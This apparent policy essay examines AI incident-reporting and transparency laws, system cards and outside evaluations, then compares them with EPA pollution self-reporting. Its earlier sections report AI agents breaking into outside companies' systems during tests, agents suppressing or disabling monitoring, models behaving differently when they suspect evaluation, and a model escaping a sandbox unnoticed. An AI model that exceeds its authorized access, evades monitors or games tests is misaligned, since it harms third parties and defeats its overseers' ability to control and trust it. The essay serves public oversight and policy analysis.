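Harm from chatbots may be the most important gap in the state laws. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over allegations about ChatGPT, including that it coached people to kill themselves. Even if the allegations are true, the state incident laws probably wouldn't cover the deaths, because they focus on catastrophes.

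The last case also resembles a real one from early October, when, according to Boone, OpenAI said that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively in ordinary work, it would fit the deception category better than the July attack did. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because reports are secret. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

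### How the public found out

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face followed its announcement with a 23-page report, which appeared alongside seven new bullet points from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, or one that preferred to keep quiet, people outside OpenAI might have waited much longer to hear about it.

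OpenAI then disclosed much more than the few basic facts that SB 53 would have required in an incident report. In its July updates, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In August, the company admitted that its staff had seen warning signs in late May. It also said that these tests had run without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

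These disclosures came under heavy pressure. Three days after OpenAI came forward, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University, was among those calling for "far more details". A company with a less famous accident would probably face less pressure and could disclose less.

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at the company for six days. They used AI agents to analyze about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at roughly $400,000.

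The investigation improved on OpenAI's first account of why the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that they did so to get the test's answers. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the answers.

But OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. METR did not examine the incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. The public got a detailed account of how the agents behaved, but had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its managers' conduct. The investigators also admitted that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

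Other companies then found similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement. On July 30, it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems through a test environment that the company had accidentally left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) brought the number of incidents to four.

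In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. By September, Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's models entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express. Reuters also linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

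Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so the deception category would not apply to them. This is a strange way to draw the line, because the companies whose systems Claude entered had the same problem whether or not Claude was honest with Anthropic about it.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

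Supporters of a narrow definition worry that a broad one would produce too many reports. AI companies monitor their systems automatically, and Sidhu and colleagues note that staff must check large numbers of alerts by hand. If every suspicious action by an agent were reportable, companies would spend time on paperwork during an emergency, and a small state office could miss an important report. NHTSA gave a similar reason for leaving near misses out of its car-crash reports.

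Reporting can expose confidential information too, because a useful report of a break-in describes a security weakness, possibly before anyone has fixed it, and may reveal how a company builds and tests its models. Companies might also look less hard for problems if they had to report each one to a regulator. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching old tests, and a lawyer might have advised against that search if the company had been required to report the results.

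The case for including near misses is that, like accidents, they help to reveal causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect detailed reports of both for this reason. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system does this for AI.

Disasters are also too rare to serve as a warning system. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 500 containment failures causes serious harm and that a company has 80 failures in a year. The chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.998 to the power of 80, or about 85 percent. If the failures double to 160 the next year, the chance is still 73 percent. A regulator who hears only about serious harm will therefore probably receive no reports in either year, even though reports of every failure would have shown the increase. Arnold and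 Llerena also point out that the public would learn of an event that kills more than 50 people without a reporting law.

This argument is stronger for unreleased models. Developers often use their most capable models before anyone else does, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, and the prototype behind the July attack was never going to be a product. SB 53 covers such models because it defines frontier models by their training, whether or not they are released. But companies publish transparency reports only when they deploy a model, so the government relies more on incident reports and confidential risk summaries for internal prototypes.

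Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report information that would change how the government or the public understands the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in areas like biology and hacking, or security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later, or combine less urgent incidents in a periodic report. The law could also let companies anonymize reports, and regulators could stop requiring reports on a category of incident once they understood it.

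This would answer most of the objections about cost, though I suspect "unexpected" would cause as many arguments as "deceptive" does now. A more physical test might work better, as it did for hard braking in California's self-driving car rules. For example, the law could require a company to report whenever its AI agent gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer. That rule would have covered the July attack and the Anthropic incidents without anyone having to decide what the agents intended.

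### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

On August 21, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but said the safeguards may still be necessary.

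Monitoring would help companies notice more incidents. But unless California also changes the definition, a company could detect an attack like the one in July within minutes and still have no clear duty to report it.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. These might have mattered more than the incident definition, since METR could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

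State attorneys general used their general powers instead. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on September 30 and sued on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation of the competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident, including by publishing technical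 and independent reports.

The complaint also gives the best available figure for how much voluntary disclosure leaves out. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. OpenAI had said in July that it knew of no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If that attack did not meet California's threshold, the others probably didn't either, and the state's official count of critical safety incidents could include none of the 80.

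## What do reports on use and on assessed risk add?

The 80 or so incidents in California's complaint would be easier to interpret if outsiders knew how much testing produced them. If OpenAI lost control of its agents in 80 test runs, the rate would be one in 125 if it did 10,000 runs, but one in 125,000 if it did 10 million. Unlike self-driving car companies, which report miles driven, frontier developers don't have to report any such total.

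For harm that hasn't happened yet, governments and the public depend mostly on what companies write about their own models.

### California's count of crisis referrals

California will soon require one figure about how people use chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service. From July 1, 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The first reports should cover 2026. Unlike frontier incident reports, this data will be public, because the office must post it online.

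The law has no size threshold, so it covers small startups that the frontier laws don't cover. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for things like customer service or productivity, most voice-controlled speakers, and video game characters that can't discuss subjects like mental health.

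It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under the law. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers explicitly market as companions. But the statute defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how it is marketed. The California Broadband & Video Association has complained that this definition is too broad, according to a California Assembly analysis of a later bill. If OpenAI decides that the law doesn't apply to ChatGPT, the state's figures will leave out a service with hundreds of millions of users.

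The text also doesn't specify whether operators should count referrals everywhere or only those to Californians, so two companies could both follow it and report numbers that aren't comparable.

An earlier draft of the law would have collected more useful data. According to another California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. The final law has none of these requirements. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they can't include the measurements or the number of users in the report, which may contain only the items the law lists.

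### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning?

OpenAI published the best-known figures on this subject voluntarily. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so The Decoder put the first figure at about 1.2 million people a week.

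To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of sensitive conversations, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to estimate how common such conversations were in real traffic. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable with these.

A classifier (software that sorts conversations into categories) makes mistakes, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15 percent, show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else (the classifier's rates are invented). It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. Only 12 percent of the flagged users would show signs of suicidal planning, and the raw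 count would be more than seven times the true number.

A company that knows its error rates can correct for them, but a small mistake in those rates can change the estimate a lot. If the classifier wrongly flags 1.1 percent of the other users and the company believes the figure is 1 percent, its corrected estimate is 0.26 percent instead of 0.15. Across 800 million users, that difference adds almost 900,000 people to the count by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem, comparing it to medical tests for rare diseases, but it didn't publish its classifier's error rates. The 1.2 million is probably best read as somewhere around a million, if the classifier is good.

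OpenAI was vaguer about how ChatGPT responded to these people. It estimated that a recent update had cut the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. It didn't give the share before or after the update for real conversations, so readers can't work out how many bad responses remained. On a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the new model met the standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent, but OpenAI cautioned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

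### What a referral count can show about harm

A referral count shows that a safeguard exists and how often it operates. If a companion app with millions of users reported no referrals in a year, the state would have good reason to ask why. If a company kept its methods and user base constant, a sharp rise in referrals would suggest that more users were in distress.

Companies will often change their methods. Referrals could double because the app has twice as many users, because an engineer made the trigger more sensitive, or because the chatbot started repeating the hotline number in every message. The yearly count is of notifications, so one person in a long crisis might account for 20 of them, and nobody can check the count against OpenAI's weekly share of users.

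The count is worst at showing the harm that legislators were worried about. If a chatbot fails to detect that a user is suicidal, or encourages him, it may issue no referral, and the conversation isn't counted. As with incident reports, a negligent operator could report a lower number than a careful one. The two counts in the earlier draft would have helped, particularly the number of times a chatbot brought up suicide, which comes much closer to measuring the product's own misbehavior. And if operators had reported both detections and referrals, a large gap between them would have exposed safeguards that didn't work.

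Neither statistic shows whether chatbots make people more or less suicidal. People in distress talk to whatever is available, which will often be ChatGPT, since it has 800 million users a week. Answering the causal question would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who didn't use one, and no disclosure law provides that comparison.

### Frameworks, system cards and internal use

The state laws require large developers to publish transparency reports and safety frameworks that include their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models. The fullest public account of a new model is usually its system card, a long document of test results.

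The confidential summaries may be the most valuable of these documents, but they are also the hardest to judge. The passage of the law that Cal OES quotes on its reporting page lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" of its choosing. The passage also requires a summary of "any assessment" but doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of what a detailed assessment of internal use can look like. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, belongs to a series published every three to six months, and revealed that Anthropic had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The report makes its case as a chain of claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and gives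 the evidence for each. It also has a long appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the less flattering disclosures in Anthropic's report, including an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behavior. Neither would be a critical safety incident unless it also led to serious harm or to a kind of deception that the incident laws cover. A good risk report can therefore reveal near misses that those laws leave out, although this one did so because Anthropic chose to publish them.

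### Comparing two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI released major models in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on September 3.

Both companies tested for dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, and misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against what the developer intended. OpenAI also ran tests that resemble its July breakout, including tests of whether the model would communicate with other agents without permission and whether it would take planted bait while stuck on a difficult hacking problem. It devoted more than 25 pages to monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch an AI system doing something wrong), but its section on internal deployment is less than a page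 long.

Anthropic mainly reports judgments against its own thresholds. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. California's reporting law probably didn't cover those incidents, even though they changed the risk assessment.

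OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. This is a large improvement on the behavior that caused the breakout. How reassuring the zero is depends on the number of attempts, since a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 attempts without misbehaving.

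Companies do publish bad results that a document written purely for marketing would leave out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, reports that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. The card also reports that the model had got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

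A greater weakness is that readers often can't tell what result would have changed the company's decision. In November, Anthropic described a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that nobody knew what higher number would have led to a different decision. If a company chooses that number after seeing the results, it can keep finding that its latest model falls just short of the threshold.

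### Who gets to test, and what they see

Anthropic's September card lists METR as an outside tester, and OpenAI's lists Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The companies choose who gets access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give AISI the model before release, although similar American organizations got it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

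The terms of outside evaluators' access matter as much as their names. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also refers readers to a separate assessment from November, for which it had much more internal information.

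That assessment shows how extra access can make reports more informative. Anthropic wrote in its September card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's November report estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The two statements are compatible, since they cover different dates and 1.9 is less than 2, but METR's estimate gives readers a much clearer idea of how close the company is to a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the company's threshold for risks from automated research.

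METR has also checked what Anthropic removes from its public documents. METR (2025) read the unredacted version of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by AI models and found that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified the redactions on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they balanced Anthropic's legitimate interests against the public's, and whether the missing text was material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages missing from the public version of a February report. METR, which has no stake in Anthropic, has read those passages, though the public still can't.

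Companies have reasonable grounds for some of this secrecy. A description of how to get past a company's monitoring is useful to an attacker. Developers also train models on text from the internet, so a future model could learn from a published report how its own monitoring works. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of the public version of its August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The state laws' exemption for trade secrets is easier to abuse, since a company could call almost anything about how it builds a model a trade secret.

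### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A few unusually detailed documents could give too favorable an impression of the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, uses 100 indicators to score what companies disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to report on their practices and collected the information themselves for six, including Anthropic and xAI. The companies then had a chance to respond.

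The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each got 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher, perhaps because their customers ask more questions.

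Usage was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data, computing power and the models' effects. Companies disclosed more about their safety evaluations, but usually not enough about the methods for an outsider to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a model could have scored well because it had seen the answers in training.

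The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the rise and later fall comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out information that had not been public, and in 2025 they substantially revised the indicators. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

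The index records whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate or the product is safe, so IBM's score of 95 isn't evidence that its models do less harm than OpenAI's. The index is a useful baseline for later editions because it came out in December 2025, a month before California's law took effect.

### Models that suspect a test

All these risk documents rely on the assumption that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and summarized it in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) that in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.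 Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs, the developer will measure a rate of about 1.4 percent. If it is suspicious in only 5 percent of real tasks, the true rate in use will be about 9.6 percent, seven times as high. But if suspicion doesn't change the model's behavior, it doesn't bias the measurement, however common it is. Testing could also overstate the rate, since a model that thinks its surroundings are fake might take risks that it would avoid in ordinary work.

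It therefore matters how much the suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior, but there is little published evidence on this. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its own behavioral tests and found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its August risk report, but a reader can't adjust a risk estimate for a bias of unknown size and direction.

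AISI's results also matter for incident reports, because companies can report only what they notice. In a simulated sandbox with weak defenses, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, while earlier models did so in less than 15 percent. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The rate in real use should be lower, because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and the monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. But reading a model's reasoning is becoming less reliable, because models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before.

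*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that frontier developers regularly disclose a few indicators of how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning. Independent evaluators could then track changes from one model to the next. Developers would also have more reason to preserve readable reasoning, because any decline would be public.

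## How accurate are pollution figures that companies report themselves?

AI companies have only recently begun to report on themselves, so outsiders have had little chance to check their figures. American factories have reported their own pollution every year since 1987, and researchers have compared those reports with air monitor readings, state records and the patterns that large sets of genuine numbers usually follow. They found signs of under-reporting, some huge over-reports, and declines in reported pollution that came partly from the rules about who has to report.

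### What the Toxics Release Inventory records

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the best-known pollutant inventory, a public register of the pollution that industrial sites report releasing. The TRI grew out of a disaster in December 1984, when a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 metric tons of toxic gas, killing an estimated 2,000 people and injuring 100,000, according to a workshop paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Shortly afterward, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in the hospital, and in 1986 Congress passed the law that created the inventory.

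Today the inventory covers chemicals that sites release, treat, burn for energy, recycle or send elsewhere (EPA, *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data*, 2025). A site must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least 10 full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is usually 25,000 pounds for a chemical the site makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it "otherwise uses", such as a solvent for cleaning equipment. The thresholds apply to each chemical separately, so a site may have to report one and not another.

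A size threshold can leave out most sites and still capture most of the pollution. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using TRI Data* (2019) compares the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with a broader register of air pollution. Only about 11 percent of the fixed sources in that register reported to the TRI in 2013, but in 2002 data the TRI contained 79 percent of the hazardous air pollutants by quantity.

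The law doesn't require sites to measure their pollution. They can use monitoring data they already collect for other reasons, or make a reasonable estimate. Sites indicate on the reporting form which method they used, such as continuous monitoring or a calculation, and EPA (2018) notes that this information is public. Many sites rely on emission factors, which are formulas for estimating the average pollution from an industrial process. In 2006, EPA's inspector general found that these formulas had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, according to the news organization ProPublica.

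Another method is a mass balance, in which a site estimates its releases by subtraction. Suppose a factory buys 10,000 pounds of a solvent, sells 7,000 pounds of it in products and captures 2,500 pounds with its filters. It then reports the remaining 500 pounds as released. With this method, a small error in one of the larger quantities can cause a large percentage error in the estimate. If the filters actually caught 2,375 pounds, 5 percent less than the factory thought, then it released 625 pounds, 25 percent more than it reported.

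Estimates aren't always worse than measurements. John Dombrowski, then associate director of EPA's TRI program division, told the 2004 workshop that some engineering estimates were probably better than some of the direct monitoring data. A measurement from one afternoon may be a poor guide to releases during the rest of the year.

### How a threshold creates a false improvement

Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical one year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 1,900. Its actual releases have fallen by 5 percent, but its reported releases have fallen by 100 percent, because the plant is now below the 25,000-pound threshold and doesn't have to file a report.

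This happens because the threshold depends on how much of the chemical a site handles, while the report covers how much escapes. Anyone who adds up the inventory effectively counts the missing report as zero. Conversely, if business picks up and the plant handles 26,000 pounds again, the inventory will show 2,000 pounds of pollution where there had apparently been none.

The federal data don't show why a site stopped reporting. It may have closed, switched to another chemical, or fallen just below the reporting threshold. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) addresses this with data from Massachusetts, which passed its own reporting law in 1989. Sites there must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question about why a site stopped reporting a chemical.

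The 2004 version of the study, which Bennear presented at the EPA workshop under the name Lori Snyder, covers 1,092 Massachusetts sites that filed 23,200 chemical reports between 1990 and 1999. In 3,758 cases, a site reported a chemical one year but not the next. Sites answered the optional question in about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of their answers they said they still used the chemical, but in an amount below the threshold.

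For the cases without an answer, Bennear predicted the reason from the site's industry, the year, its past releases and how far its use had exceeded the threshold. The closer a site had been to the threshold, the more likely it was to have dropped below it. Companies trimming their use to avoid reporting would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary changes in production, which would push more of the nearby sites below the threshold.

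Nobody knew how much these sites released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear calculated the state's decline in pollution under three assumptions. On-site releases go into the air, water or ground at the site, while total releases also include waste sent elsewhere.

| Assumption about sites that fell below the threshold | Decline in on-site releases, 1990–1999 | Decline in total releases, 1991–1999 | Decline in total releases, 1990–1999 |
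|---|---|---|---|
| They release nothing | 75.7% | 53.9% | 36.7% |
| Their releases follow the average trend at reporting sites | 68.2% | 36.4% | 8.7% |
| They release the last reported amount every year | 43.1% | 30.9% | 0.6% |

The first row shows what people assume when they add up the reports. The gap between the first and last rows produces Bennear's main result, that non-reporting may explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline.

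That is a worst case because it assumes that every site that dropped out made no further progress for the rest of the decade. Under the middle assumption, non-reporting explains only about 10 percent of the decline in on-site releases, but about a third of the decline in total releases since 1991. The result also depends on Bennear's predictions for the sites that didn't answer the question. If we count only the sites that said they had gone below the threshold, the maximum is between 15 and 17 percent.

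The starting year matters even more. Reported total releases jumped between 1990 and 1991, and Bennear calculated the 40 percent figure for total releases from 1991. If the comparison starts in 1990 instead, almost the whole decline in total releases disappears in the worst case. On-site releases fell by at least 43 percent under all three assumptions, so that improvement was real if the reports were accurate, though disclosure may not have caused it.

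Missing releases distort the rankings of individual sites more than the overall trend. Bennear sorted sites into quarters by their reported releases, then sorted them again after adding worst-case estimates of the missing releases. In the published study, up to 45 percent of the rankings could be wrong. The table in the 2004 version suggests 55 percent, since only 2,950 of the 6,590 rankings (45 percent) stay in the same quarter.

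The mistakes were concentrated among the sites that looked cleanest. In the worst case, 66 percent of the rankings in the best quarter should have been lower, while only 24 percent of those in the worst quarter should have been higher. A site that stops reporting looks clean even if it still pollutes, while a site that reports very large releases usually does belong among the worst. An environmental group can therefore use the inventory to identify the worst polluters more reliably than it can identify the cleanest sites.

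Massachusetts isn't typical. Its sites released an average of about 23,000 pounds in the 1990s, compared with about 166,000 pounds elsewhere, so more of them may have been near the threshold. There is also some national evidence from 2001, when EPA cut the threshold for lead to 100 pounds. The number of sites reporting lead more than quadrupled, from 1,997 to 8,444, but reported releases rose by only 18 percent, from 374 million pounds to 443 million. About half of that increase came from sites that hadn't reported lead the year before, so the high threshold had hidden many sites but a fairly modest share of the lead.

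Someone comparing the two years without knowing about the new rule would still conclude that lead pollution had jumped. The same mistake was easy to make in the program's first years, when the reporting threshold for making or processing a chemical fell from 75,000 pounds in 1987 to 50,000 in 1988 and then to 25,000. EPA leaves 1987 off its trend chart because the higher threshold makes that year hard to compare with later ones.

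Bennear suggested adding the Massachusetts question to the federal form, and said the only sure way to remove the distortion was to abolish the thresholds. Dombrowski told the workshop that "that's not going to happen". His office was then considering raising the thresholds to reduce paperwork.

### Checking reports against the air

Thresholds explain missing reports, but checking the reports that sites do file is harder, because a site that under-reports may avoid inspections and outsiders can't see inside its smokestacks. Inaccurate figures can come from fraud or honest mistakes, as the book chapter *Validity and Self-Reported Data* points out, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

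De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA monitors. Measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount when reported emissions dropped sharply.

This is good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the plants lied. A monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic, other industries and plants too small to report. Suppose a plant produces 40 percent of the lead in the air at a monitor and cuts its emissions in half. The monitor will show a drop of only 20 percent, even if the plant's report is accurate.

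### Benford's law

De Marchi and Hamilton therefore used a second test, based on the first digits of the reported figures. One might expect a number to be as likely to begin with 9 as with 1. But in many large collections of data, such as the drainage areas of rivers, low first digits are much more common. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

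For the digit 1, this is log₁₀(2), or 30.1 percent. For the digit 9, it is log₁₀(10/9), or 4.6 percent.

Steady growth helps show why this happens. If a plant's emissions rise by 10 percent a year, they take more than seven years to get from 1,000 pounds to 2,000, and the figure begins with a 1 throughout. They take only about a year to get from 9,000 to 10,000. Data tend to fit the law when they range over several orders of magnitude, as emissions do. People who make up numbers often don't know about the law, so their figures may not fit it.

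De Marchi and Hamilton first checked whether the monitored concentrations of a chemical followed the expected pattern, in which each higher digit is less common than the last. If they did, the figures that plants reported should have followed it too, but those for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

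Later studies were more favorable to the inventory. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied digit tests to lead reports from before and after the 2001 rule and found that accuracy improved significantly. This surprised them, because the rule required more of companies while the chance of an audit and the expected penalties for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that companies improved their record-keeping to meet the rule's specific requirements and also became more careful as public awareness of lead's dangers grew.

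If this is right, a duty to report can improve the data without many inspections, because a company has to build a system for counting before it can file. But the 2001 rule also required thousands of smaller users of lead to report. Their reports could have widened the range of figures, and figures with a wider range often fit Benford's law better even if they are no more accurate. Comparing the same sites before and after the rule would be more convincing than comparing all reports.

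Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024), in *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, examined total chemical releases from 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters. The first digits fit Benford's law closely, with the share of sites for each digit differing from the expected share by about a third of a percentage point on average. The second digits and the first two digits together also fit. Osiecki and colleagues take this as a sign that errors or manipulation aren't widespread, although they say that their study doesn't confirm any individual figure.

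These results don't really conflict with de Marchi and Hamilton's, because Osiecki and colleagues pooled all the chemicals. Inaccurate reports for lead or nitric acid could easily go unnoticed among accurate reports for hundreds of others.

### What a digit test can prove

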